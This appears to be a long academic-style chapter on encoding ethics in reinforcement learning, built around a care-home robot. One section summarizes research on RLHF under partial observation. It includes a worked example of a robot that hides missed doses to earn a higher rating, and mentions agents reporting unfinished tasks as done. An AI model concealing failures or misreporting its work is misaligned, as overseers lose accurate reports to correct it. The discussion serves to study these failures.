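A reward also can't favor a virtue that never affects what an agent does. Suppose one robot would lie to an inspector and another wouldn't, but no inspector ever visits. Both robots behave identically and earn the same return, so no reward can rank the honest one higher. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, rule out such preferences by assuming that policies which produce the same histories are equally good. That assumption is reasonable for most engineering tasks, but anyone who regards honesty as a disposition will reject it. A designer can partly get around the problem by having someone play the inspector during training, but this covers only the temptations the designer thinks of.

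Suppose a designer keeps a separate reward for each virtue. Skalse and Abate showed that one Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way only if the designer combines the separate rewards as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it can't do so if the designer sets strict priorities among the rewards, sets minimum thresholds for them, or judges each policy by its worst score.

Caution about risk is also hard to write as a reward. Skalse and Abate give an example in which a policy that reliably earns 5 may be preferable to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the second averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by transforming the total, for example by taking its square root. Step-by-step rewards can't reproduce this transformation. If the first step earns 4 and the second 5, the square root of the total is 3, of which the first step accounts for 2. The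 second step must therefore add 1, but it would have to add about 2.2 if the first had earned nothing, so its reward depends on what came before. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, step-by-step rewards can only reproduce transformations that multiply every total by the same positive number and add a constant.

Skalse and Abate call their third kind of task modal. It concerns what the agent could have done or could still do. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. A care home might want a resident to always be able to change her mind, whether or not she does. An engineer who knows the building and its routines can list the situations in which the resident could no longer do so and attach a penalty to each. The list would be different in another home, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward captures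 a task of this kind in every environment.

### Five conditions for a reward

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. They start with preferences between histories, and between lotteries in which chance selects a history. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
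- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing both A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition, which is new, is that putting the same event in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the event, but can't reverse it. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from event to event, can represent preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions.

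The fairness rule violates the fifth condition. It is better for the second resident to get the same treatment as the first, so changing the first resident's treatment from a to b reverses the order of the two futures.

Some moral views violate the other conditions. Bowling and colleagues mention that values such as justice and mercy may not be comparable, which would violate completeness. Fair lotteries pose a problem for independence. Suppose two residents have equal claims to the only room with a view of the garden. Many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the room to either resident outright. But the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the returns of the two allocations, so it can never be higher than both. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967 to John Harsanyi's argument that the good of a society is a weighted sum of individual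 utilities. Skalse and Abate's result about weighted sums is a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning, so it is open to the same moral objection.

### Putting the past into the state

As with the two conversations, recording the first decision in the state solves the problem. If the reward is 1 when the second treatment matches the first and 0 otherwise, both fair policies are worth γ and both unfair ones are worth 0.

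Bowling and colleagues note that the four older conditions are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history. The reward for each event is then the value of the history with it minus the value of the history without it. But they add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to calculate such a reward, because it could require a complete record of the past.

Even a selective record can produce a very large number of cases to learn. Suppose the robot has 20 independent commitments, such as promises to call a resident's daughter or to keep a door closed, and each is either outstanding or not. That gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If the robot can also be in 500 physical situations, a table that lists every possibility separately has about 524 million entries, and visiting one a second would take more than 16 years. The difficulty is getting enough experience to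 learn what to do in each combination, since storing the commitments themselves takes only 20 bits.

A network can do without most of that experience if the commitments don't affect each other. A promise to call a daughter usually requires the same act whether or not a door should be closed, so the network can learn about each promise largely separately. Exceptions occur when promises conflict, as when the robot has agreed to be in two rooms at six o'clock.

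### Reward machines and temporal logic

A reward machine keeps only the parts of the past that matter for the reward. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur, and the reward depends on the move it makes. It needs four states for the fairness rule.

| Machine's present state | What the robot does | Machine's next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
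| Start | Gives the first resident a | First got a | 0 |
| Start | Gives the first resident b | First got b | 0 |
| First got a | Gives the second resident a | Finished | 1 |
| First got a | Gives the second resident b | Finished | 0 |
| First got b | Gives the second resident b | Finished | 1 |
| First got b | Gives the second resident a | Finished | 0 |

The robot should also be able to observe which state the machine is in. Otherwise the same treatment of the second resident would sometimes earn a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, and nothing the robot observes would explain the difference. A designer can write a small machine for each of 20 promises and add up their rewards. This is much easier than listing a million combinations, though the robot still has to learn to act well in all those combinations.

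In linear temporal logic, a goal is a formula about a whole sequence of events. The formula can combine ordinary connectives such as "and", "or" and "not" with "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". A robot's duty to keep its promises could be written as "always, if the robot makes a promise, it eventually keeps it". The formula is either true or false of the whole sequence, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true.

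The formula is either true or false, so it measures degrees poorly. A robot that is certain to break one promise in its working life scores 0, the same as a robot that breaks them all. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so keeping a promise in ten years scores the same as keeping it tonight. A reward machine with discounting can count broken promises and reward early fulfilment more than late fulfilment, but it can't score the two equally, as the formula does.

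*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal. It proves that reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't, and concludes that no option is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. The most general options, such as assigning an arbitrary score to every complete course of events, can represent almost any moral evaluation, but nobody has a good general method for training agents on them.

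Both tools also assume that events have already been identified. Something has to detect that the robot has made a promise before the machine can change state or the formula can be evaluated as true. A robot that says "I'll see what I can do" may or may not have made one.

### Whether every moral theory maximises something

Some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can be recast as a requirement to bring about the best outcome, which they call consequentializing the theory. Suppose a theory forbids lying even when a lie would make everyone happier. A consequentializer counts the lie itself as part of the outcome and ranks outcomes that contain it below those that don't, so following the rule against lying becomes choosing the best outcome. If this always works, a designer might be able to write any moral theory as a reward.

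Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that not every moral theory can be recast as a consequentialist one. On his definition, a consequentialist theory must rank outcomes the same way for all agents, leave at least one permissible option in every choice, and give verdicts that fit a single ranking across different choices. Each of these requirements rules out some moral theories.

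A moral theory might forbid a robot to lie even to prevent two other robots from lying. A ranking of outcomes shared by all agents would treat one lie as better than two, so the theory needs a ranking specific to the robot, on which its own lie is worse than two lies by others. Brown doesn't count that as consequentialism, though other philosophers, including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, are willing to use such rankings. Brown's restriction hardly matters to an engineer, because each robot can have its own reward.

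Moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are more of a problem. Under a theory that permits only the best option, the options can't all be wrong, because one is always at least as good as the rest. A reward will still lead the robot to the least bad act, which may be all it needs in the moment, but the robot won't learn from the ranking alone that it owes somebody an apology.

The requirement of a single ranking fails in some seemingly ordinary cases. Suppose a lifeguard can save a drowning child only by losing a leg. Many people think he may go in or stay ashore, so the two options tie. Now suppose there are two children, and he could save both at the same cost. He may still stay ashore, but if he goes in, it would be wrong to save only one. Staying ashore now ranks above saving one child, although the two tied before. A consequentializer can restore the ranking by distinguishing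 "saved one child" from "saved one child when he could have saved two". The outcome then includes what the agent could have done, as in Skalse and Abate's modal tasks. The more such facts the outcome may include, the less we learn about any theory from the claim that every theory maximises something.

Even a successful recasting gives an engineer much less than a Markov reward. The fairness rule is easy to consequentialize by ranking every history with equal treatment above every history without it, but the proof shows that no Markov reward on the original states produces that ranking. A ranking also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another, and the robot needs this information when it has to take risks. Someone must also know which acts the theory permits before they can construct the ranking.

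### How researchers have specified ethics so far

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work published before January 2024. They narrowed 605 search results to 62 papers according to their introduction, or 48 according to their account of the selection. Most researchers had put the ethics into the reward. The review lists 22 papers that changed the reward function, 8 that changed the policy and 3 that changed the value function, which estimates future reward. Many of the papers gave the agent an ethical reward alongside the one for its ordinary task, and others treated ethics as a constraint and penalized violations.

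Few of the papers stated the moral theory behind their rewards. The reviewers classified 13 as using the values of human experts, 12 as deontological, 11 as consequentialist and 4 as based on virtue ethics, with some papers in more than one group. These figures are rough, because a paper that didn't mention rules or norms counted as consequentialist by default. The reviewers listed only two papers under POMDPs, so nearly all this work did not address how to infer a morally important state from incomplete observations.

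The most common test was to share resources fairly among several agents. The proof about equal treatment doesn't rule this out, because a simulated world can include each agent's holdings in the state, and a reward can then depend on how equal they are. Other tests were less obviously about ethics. In two papers an agent had to play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts, and in another a robot chef learned to cook meals its owner would like. Researchers usually compared their agents with ones that had no ethical component, and seldom used the same tests, so the results don't show which way of specifying ethics works best.

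Mujtaba and colleagues, and Vishwanath and Omlin, made similar changes in the more recent experiments described earlier. They still needed a source for the ethical signal, such as a classifier trained on people's labels or a trait score written into a game.

Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed didn't say who decides what is right. In the others, it was the designer, an expert who demonstrated good behaviour, or the user. They urge researchers to state their own ethical assumptions, because others who extend the work may otherwise adopt them without noticing. Letting users set the ethics makes the choice visible, but the reviewers warn that it also shifts responsibility away from the developer and can make a system tiresome to use.

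## What praise, blame and example can teach

If an expert or a user decides what is right, the robot has to learn that person's standard from what they say and do. They might praise or blame the robot, show it how to behave, or answer its questions. This helps only if the praise, conduct or answer depends on what is right in a way the robot's designer understands.

### Judgments that no later event checks

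A doctor predicts that a resident's blood pressure will rise above 160 within a week if she stops taking her tablets. A week later, the nurse measures it. After a hundred such forecasts, someone who knows no medicine can count how often the doctor was right. The doctor also says that the robot was wrong to remind the resident a third time. No measurement will settle this, because two people could agree about everything that happened to her and still disagree about the reminder.

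The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that we can't identify moral experts, even though some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) explains that she thinks we lack an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who gets these questions right. She adds that philosophers have examined them thoroughly without agreeing.

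McGrath's argument concerns hotly contested questions, and much of a care-home robot's work doesn't raise any. Nearly everyone agrees that the robot mustn't hit a resident, so a designer could test potential teachers on cases like that. But the test wouldn't distinguish a nurse who would report a refused tablet from one who would keep it private. McGrath also isn't sceptical about all moral learning. According to *Moral Knowledge* (Phillips, 2020), a review of her later book, her working hypothesis is that we can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways we acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, and that our efforts can fail in all the same ways.

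Outcomes provide a partial check on advice. If residents sleep better and quarrel less after the robot starts following a nurse's advice, that is some evidence that the advice was good. The evidence is weaker when doing right requires a sacrifice. A resident may also be happier because the robot lies to her about how often her son calls, but her happiness doesn't show that the lie was right.

### People with something at stake

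When the robot reports that a resident refused her tablet, the nurse praises it because the report helps complete the nurse's records, and the resident blames it because she loses some privacy. If the designer scores praise as 1 and blame as −1 and adds them, the robot receives 0, the same score it would receive if nobody had reacted.

The designer might give less weight to praise and blame from people who stand to gain. In a passage Sherman quotes, McGrath accepts that the abolitionists had good reason to think financial interests in the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. We have no independent check on whether money distorts moral views, but Sherman replies that it clearly distorts other kinds of judgment, so we can reasonably infer that it distorts these too. By the same reasoning, a designer could discount praise from staff who get home earlier when residents swallow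 their tablets quickly. But the people with the most at stake often know the most about what happened. A nurse from another home would have no stake in the report, but she wouldn't know why the resident stopped taking her tablets.

Treating everyone as equally credible isn't neutral either, because, as Sherman points out, it would require a person to confidently adopt the view of any large majority. He tentatively thinks human cloning isn't inherently wrong, but he would have to become highly confident that it is after seeing a poll of Americans. A robot that gave equal weight to nine hurried staff members and one resident would likewise become confident that it should hurry her.

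Feedback also comes mainly from people who are able and willing to give it. Suppose each report does the nurse 1 unit of good and the resident 2 units of harm. The nurse praises the robot after 90% of reports, but residents complain after only 20%, because some don't know about the report and others are reluctant to complain. The robot's average feedback is 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, so it learns to report more often even though each report does more harm than good. Waiting longer for complaints might help, although a resident who resents a report tonight may be grateful for it next month. Even the immediate, correctly labelled praise in BridgeWorld could push its agents towards too much courage.

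### An evaluator who sees only the reports

A fair evaluator who wants only the best for the residents can still reward the wrong robot if she sees only part of what it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of an agent's performances, a program infers what they value from their choices, and the agent is trained to produce more of it. Earlier theoretical work had assumed that the evaluators see everything.

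A supervisor compares three robots by their logs. Each robot offers residents 100 doses, and each dose taken is worth 1. An honest robot gets residents to take 60 doses and reports the other 40 as missed. A concealing robot gets them to take only 50 and reports no misses. A third robot is also honest, but it spends so much time filming every swallow for the log that residents take only 55 doses. When the log contains neither a film nor a reported miss, the supervisor has to guess what happened.

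| Robot | Doses taken | What the log contains | Rating from a supervisor who trusts silence | Rating from one who thinks half of silences hide a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 40 misses, 60 silences | 60 | 30 |
| Concealing | 50 | 100 silences | 100 | 50 |
| Honest, with films | 55 | 45 misses, 55 films | 55 | 55 |

The trusting supervisor prefers the robot that conceals and the sceptical one prefers the robot that films, but neither chooses the robot that does the most for the residents.

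Lang and colleagues write G(s) for the true value of a course of events s, and O(s) for what the evaluator observes of it. She forms a belief B about what may have happened, and the apparent value is the average over those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

They assume that she usually prefers the performance with the higher apparent value, and more reliably the larger the difference. The probability that she prefers performance 1 to performance 2 is

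1 / (1 + e^(−β(G_obs(1) − G_obs(2))))

where β measures how sensitive she is to differences. With β = 0.1, the trusting supervisor prefers the concealing robot to the honest one about 98% of the time. If she could see every dose, she would prefer it only 27% of the time. More comparisons would only let the program estimate her mistaken preference more precisely.

The two wrong choices illustrate two failures that Lang and colleagues define. In deceptive inflation, a policy gains a higher apparent value than a reference policy because the evaluator overestimates it more. The trusting supervisor overestimates the honest robot by 0 and the concealing robot by 50. In overjustification, a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimate but does less real good than the reference policy. The robot that films removes the sceptical supervisor's underestimate of 30 but gives up five doses to do so. Lang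 and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy with the highest apparent value but not the highest true value must show at least one of these failures relative to a policy with the highest true value but not the highest apparent value.

The sceptical supervisor rates the concealing robot correctly at 50, but only because her guess about silence happens to fit that robot. The guess does not fit the honest robot, whose silence always means that the resident took her dose. If the supervisor knew exactly how each robot behaves and reasoned perfectly, she would interpret silence from either robot correctly. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and note that an evaluator with this knowledge could give correct feedback without observing anything.

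Spot checks are more practical. A nurse could count the leftover tablets for a random tenth of the silences. Among the concealing robot's 100 silences, she would find about five hidden misses, which would lower its rating from the trusting supervisor to 95. The honest robot's rating would still be 60. For the honest robot to come out ahead, the home would have to deduct more than a further 7 points for each hidden miss she found. With fewer checks, the deduction would have to be larger.

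Lang and colleagues prove which behaviour such feedback rewards, but whether agents learn to exploit it is an empirical question. They cite two studies from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of the situation or had limited time. Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this. The text-game agents that Mujtaba and colleagues trained only for points behaved worse than agents choosing at random, and the tool-using agents that Shapira and colleagues studied sometimes reported unfinished tasks as done. Neither result shows that an agent meant to fool an evaluator, but training can reinforce deceptive behaviour without that intent, because an agent will make more false reports of success if they earn praise, even by accident.

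### What a silent log leaves open

A designer who knows the supervisor's beliefs could correct for them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator. Standard RLHF never learned the best policy, while the corrected version learned it in three of the four, though partly by luck in one of those.

Correcting for an evaluator's beliefs has a limit, because her choices don't show how she values each of the outcomes that look the same to her. Suppose the supervisor believes that 80% of the residents whose doses leave a silent log took them willingly and 20% gave in to pressure. From her comparisons, a program that knows these beliefs infers that a silent dose is worth 0.6 to her on average. She may value a willing dose at 1 and a pressured one at −1, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. But her comparisons would be the same if she valued a willing dose at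 0.5 and a pressured one at 1, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 is also 0.6. If the program adopts the second pair of values, the robot will learn to press residents, even though the program has the supervisor's beliefs right.

Lang and colleagues also leave out direct reports from the agent to the evaluator about how things went. In their model, what she observes depends on the state of the world. The omission matters for a talking robot, which can influence its supervisor's belief much more by saying "She swallowed it" than by staying silent.

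### Learning from people we admire

Berberich and Diepold list three sources from which a machine could learn a moral reward: other people's reactions, reflection on its own past acts, and the example of morally excellent people. Reflection can reveal a mistake that nobody else noticed, such as a resident whom the robot forgot to visit. But the robot judges its acts by its own standard, so if it has learned to value only swallowed tablets, it will count accepting a resident's refusal as a mistake.

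Exemplars appear to avoid this difficulty, because a learner can follow a good person without first knowing what goodness is. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has built a moral theory on this idea. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019) explains it by comparison with the word "water". People can use the word correctly without a definition or any knowledge of chemistry, as long as they know which substance it refers to. Similarly, they can pick out good people through admiration and then study them to find out what their goodness consists of. Closer study may show that someone they admired didn't deserve it.

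Govindarajulu and colleagues turned this theory into formal logic. In their system, an agent admires another's act if it is pleased by the act and believes the act was good. An act is good if its total utility is above zero. Over a fixed period, the program adds the utility of every condition the act brings about and subtracts the utility of every condition it ends. Someone becomes an exemplar for the agent once the agent has admired their acts at least n times.

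The agent then looks for the exemplar's traits. A trait pairs a kind of situation with a kind of act, and the exemplar must have performed the act in at least m such situations. The agent generalises from "honest when talking with Jack" and "honest when talking with Jill" to "honest when talking with anyone", and from then on acts that way itself. This takes far fewer examples than training a network, but the agent can't learn any exceptions from two examples. For example, a care-home robot with this trait would answer truthfully if a burglar asked which residents keep jewellery in their rooms.

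Govindarajulu and colleagues tested the system in a small simulated market. One agent truthfully said that one item was new and another was old. A second agent observed this, learned to report the condition of items truthfully, and correctly described a third item as old. But the researchers had told the system in advance that the first agent was an exemplar, so the test didn't show whether admiration would have identified the right agent to learn from.

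Admiration depends on the utilities, and Govindarajulu and colleagues leave open where they should come from. If a robot assigns utility only to residents swallowing their tablets, it will admire a nurse who secretly crushes the tablets into their yoghurt, and after n secret doses she will be its exemplar. Admiration may help people because they respond to kindness and deceit before they have any theory of either. In the logical version, somebody has to supply that response as numbers.

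The definition of a virtue has a related weakness, which is that it can include morally irrelevant habits. A person counts as virtuous if at least n agents treat her as an exemplar, and a trait counts as a virtue if at least n virtuous people have it. Drinking tea at four o'clock would therefore count as a virtue if at least n admired nurses did it.

### Choosing the exemplar

Berberich and Diepold suggest that each culture could choose its exemplars democratically. They mention Plutarch's biographies, the Bible and accounts of Muhammad as possible sources, since people have long used such texts for moral education. But they think these records are too small for a machine to learn from reliably, and that the situations in them are too different from those of today. They propose a modern equivalent of Plutarch's biographies, in which a system would record how many people acted in a standard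 set of situations.

Berberich and Diepold acknowledge that such recordings would be only as good as the people in them. They expect participants who know they are being recorded to behave better than usual. This would improve the examples, but it would also remove the best evidence of whether someone is honest, which is how they act when they think nobody is watching.

Voting on exemplars doesn't provide the missing check, because voters from different traditions will admire people who would have disagreed with each other. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on which moral theory is correct. Someone who thinks ethics is about welfare might look for a nurse whose patients do well, while someone who thinks it is about duties might look for one who never breaks a promise. A care home could still choose exemplars for its own purposes, such as three nurses whom both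 residents and staff trust, and claim only that the robot should learn that home's standards.

The robot also differs from any nurse it learns from. When a frightened resident refuses her medicine, a good nurse may sit on the bed and take her hand. A robot that copied these movements might frighten the resident more. It should instead pursue the nurse's goal, which means working out what the nurse values from her actions.

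### Two sets of values behind the same conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to do this, starts with someone's behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. The robot can then train on that reward and act well in situations the nurse never faced. Berberich and Diepold favour this method partly because nobody has to write the reward by hand. A handwritten reward can miss what its designer wants, as in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent never finished the course because it could score more by driving in circles.

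To infer someone's values from her behaviour, the program also needs to know how her values lead to her actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this connection her planner. A planner takes a reward and produces a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The program observes only the policy, so it has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

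Imagine a nurse who always asks residents before giving them medicine and never presses them. Here are two explanations of her conduct:

| Planner | Reward for asking | Reward for pressing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the act with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Asks |
| Chooses the act with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Asks |

On the second explanation, the nurse wants to press residents but always fails because she chooses whatever she values least. This is absurd, but it predicts her behavior as accurately as the first. If the robot accepts it and competently pursues the inferred reward, it will press residents because 0 is more than −1.

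The same trick works for any person in any situation. Let p be a planner, R a reward and p(R) the resulting policy. Define the opposite planner, −p, as one that does with each reward what p does with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves every action unchanged. Watching the nurse for longer, or in more homes, can't distinguish the two pairs. In fact, Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward at all is compatible with any behaviour. One planner would make the nurse act as she does whatever she values, and it fits a reward of zero for everything.

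Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. In any reasonable programming language, reversing both takes only a few extra characters, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. They also argue, without claiming a proof, that the sensible explanation of a real person is more complicated than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how much each of her biases affects each decision, while an explanation on which she would act the same way whatever she valued only has to describe her behaviour.

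A program that assumes people choose well apart from random slips would reject the absurd explanation of the nurse's conduct. But people also make systematic mistakes. If she stops asking residents what they want near the end of every 12-hour shift, the program will infer that she values their choices less in the evening, when she may only be tired. She might say she regrets those evenings. To use this as evidence, the program must assume her regret reflects her values better than her conduct does.

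Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't establish them. They compare their result to David Hume's point that we can't derive an ought from an is without a further premise. People do often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share such assumptions, which McDowell might have described as sharing a form of life.

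The result is a limited problem for exemplar learning. A designer who chooses a nurse for her practical wisdom has already assumed that her conduct mostly expresses good values, which rules out the explanation that she fails at everything she wants. A robot that only copies her conduct in familiar situations doesn't need to choose between the explanations, because they predict the same conduct. The choice matters when the robot meets a new situation or acts more effectively than she could.

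### Cake or death

If conduct and praise leave the robot uncertain about the standard, it could admit this and ask. Berberich and Diepold recommend that a moral machine always be uncertain about its reward, so that it doesn't try to exploit a flawed one. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, show how this could work by treating the correct moral standard as a hidden part of the state in a POMDP. The agent can then learn about the standard by asking, as the care-home robot did about the pocketed tablet.

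Their example is a deliberately silly problem called Cake or Death, which they take from Stuart Armstrong. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical. If baking is ethical, a cake is worth 1 and killing is worth 0. If killing is ethical, killing three people is worth 3 and a cake is worth 0. The agent has three policies worth comparing:

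- bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- ask, then do what the answer favours: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

So the agent asks what the hidden standard favours. Armstrong had worried that an agent with uncertain values might avoid information, because an answer could change its goal to one that is harder to achieve. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman prevent this by keeping the goal fixed. The agent's goal is to do what the hidden standard favours, and an answer changes only its belief about what that is.

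The calculation assumes that the companion always answers truthfully, knows the correct standard and can be consulted without penalty. If the companion is right with probability a, asking and obeying is worth 0.5 × a × 1 + 0.5 × a × 3 = 2a. This is more than 1.5 only if a is above 0.75. With a companion who is right 70% of the time, the best policy is to kill three people without asking.

The agent is so ready to kill because the example has no penalty for killing when killing is wrong. With a penalty of 100, killing at once would be worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 100 = −48.5. The agent would bake a cake whatever the companion said, unless a was above about 0.97. This is much more sensible, but it depends on the designer telling the agent how bad the mistake would be.

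The example also assumes a common scale for the two moral standards, but such a scale is often hard to create, according to *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. If the designer had written 0.9 instead of 3, killing at once would be worth 0.45, and baking would be worth more.

McGrath's argument causes the most trouble for the number a. An engineer can estimate how reliable a thermometer is by comparing it with a better one. To estimate how often a companion gives the right moral answer, she would need another way to find the right answers, and there is no agreed way to do that for contested questions. The designer of a POMDP still has to specify in advance how likely each answer is under each standard, so the agent can update its beliefs correctly and still be relying on somebody's guess about the companion's reliability.

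Asking can also lose more than it gains. In another example from Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, a robot has to fetch an object from a burning room and doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. A long route avoids the fire and is worth 5.7 either way. A short route through the fire is worth 6.5 if the owner cares more about the object and −11 if she cares more about the robot. Asking subtracts 0.5. They conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. By their own figures, though, asking beats the long route only if the robot already thinks it at least 63% likely that she cares more about the object. At even odds, asking is worth 5.6 on average, even before any discount for delay, so the robot should take the long route without asking.

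Abel, MacGlashan and Littman point out that an agent counting such harms wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether doing so is unethical, because the harm would far outweigh the value of the information. This is reassuring, but it's true only if the standards the agent gives most weight already count the experiments as horrible.

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman leave open who should teach the agent. One person could do all the teaching and take responsibility for what the agent does, or the agent could learn everyone's preferences and try to satisfy some combination of them. The nurse and the resident may give the care-home robot opposite answers about whether to report a missed tablet. They also warn that an agent might apply an answer outside its original context. A resident who tells the robot not to report a missed tablet probably still wants it to report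 a pain in her chest.

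## Learning the whole mapping from recorded human judgments

A robot that asks a nurse or a resident what to do learns about one case at a time. Its designer could instead collect thousands of people's verdicts on cases and train a model to predict the verdict on a new one. The model learns a single function from descriptions to verdicts, so it needs no separate parts for choosing a virtue, describing an act or scoring an outcome. Researchers have tried this with the narrow decision of who should receive a donated kidney and with short descriptions of almost anything people do.

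### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) describe a transplant surgeon whose hospital woke him at three in the morning to choose which of his patients should receive a kidney. He had only a few minutes, not enough to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a model that predicts what he would decide if he were rested, informed and unbiased. He would still make the decision, but he would have a reason to reconsider if it differed from the model's prediction.

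They propose to build it in five steps:

1. Ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should affect the choice, and which should not.
2. Remove vague and duplicate features, add any that ethicists have proposed, and check the list with new participants.
3. Show people pairs of patients whose features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney.
4. Fit a model that predicts each person's choices.
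5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

In early surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records and dependent children. The model uses the approved features as its inputs, so it needs much less data than one that processes every word of a description.

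Researchers can't ask about every conflict. If each of eight features favours one patient or the other, there are 127 patterns of conflict, and with 20 features there are 524,287, even before anyone varies how large the differences are. The model has to fill in the rest. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature F a weight β and predicts the odds of choosing patient A over patient B from the differences between them:

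ln(P(A)/P(B)) = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

For example, a model fitted to someone's choices might give a weight of 0.4 to each dependent child and 0.05 to each year of life gained. Patient A has two children and would gain 10 years, while B has none and would gain 25. A's score minus B's is 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, so the model gives A a 51% chance of being chosen. If B would gain 45 years instead, the difference is −0.95 and A's chance falls to 28%.

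Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that moral considerations add up like this. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but much less if he has been convicted of child abuse. They expect machine learning to capture some of these interactions, but not all.

The last and most ambitious step is to correct participants' judgments for ignorance, bias and confusion. To correct for ignorance, researchers can give participants more information and see whether their choices change. To correct for bias, they can leave out race, then check whether another feature, such as postal code, is standing in for it by comparing how often otherwise similar black and white patients would get a kidney. Confusion is harder to correct. A participant who relies on waiting time when she sees nine features, but not when she sees three, may be overwhelmed, or she may be using it sensibly to break a tie.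 Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that these two cases are hard to tell apart.

Researchers can check the fitted model against people's actual choices, but they can only partly check the corrected model, because nobody is fully informed and free of bias. The correction also depends on someone's view of which influences are errors, much as inferring a nurse's values from her conduct required assumptions about her mistakes.

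### Answers that change between sessions

Anyone who models a person's moral views assumes that those views are settled. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients, with the order of the patients and their features changed. In the larger of two studies, which recruited 82 people, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time for three easy pairs but 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial ones.

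Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the features conflicted more. These changes limit how accurate any model can be. If someone chooses patient A in 80% of sessions and nothing in the description explains the other 20%, a model can do no better than to predict "A" every time, which is right 80% of the time. But the person's answers in any two sessions would match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A good model can therefore predict someone's next answer better than their last answer does.

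Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then grouped participants by how stable their answers and models were. Neural networks trained on one person at a time had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. In the least stable group, errors usually increased with time since training.

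A designer then has to decide which answers to use. The most stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. This may be because they got tired, which would make their early answers better evidence of their values, or because they worked out what they cared about, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and suggest also collecting people's reasons. The participants were lay people choosing between imaginary patients over a few days, so doctors' answers might be more stable, and anyone's might change more over several years.

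In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about their choices. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. For instance, someone might think that having children matters but the number of children doesn't. With a weight of 0.4 per child, the model would give a parent of four a 77% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical parent of one, while this person would see a tie. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview, and six lacked confidence in their judgments.

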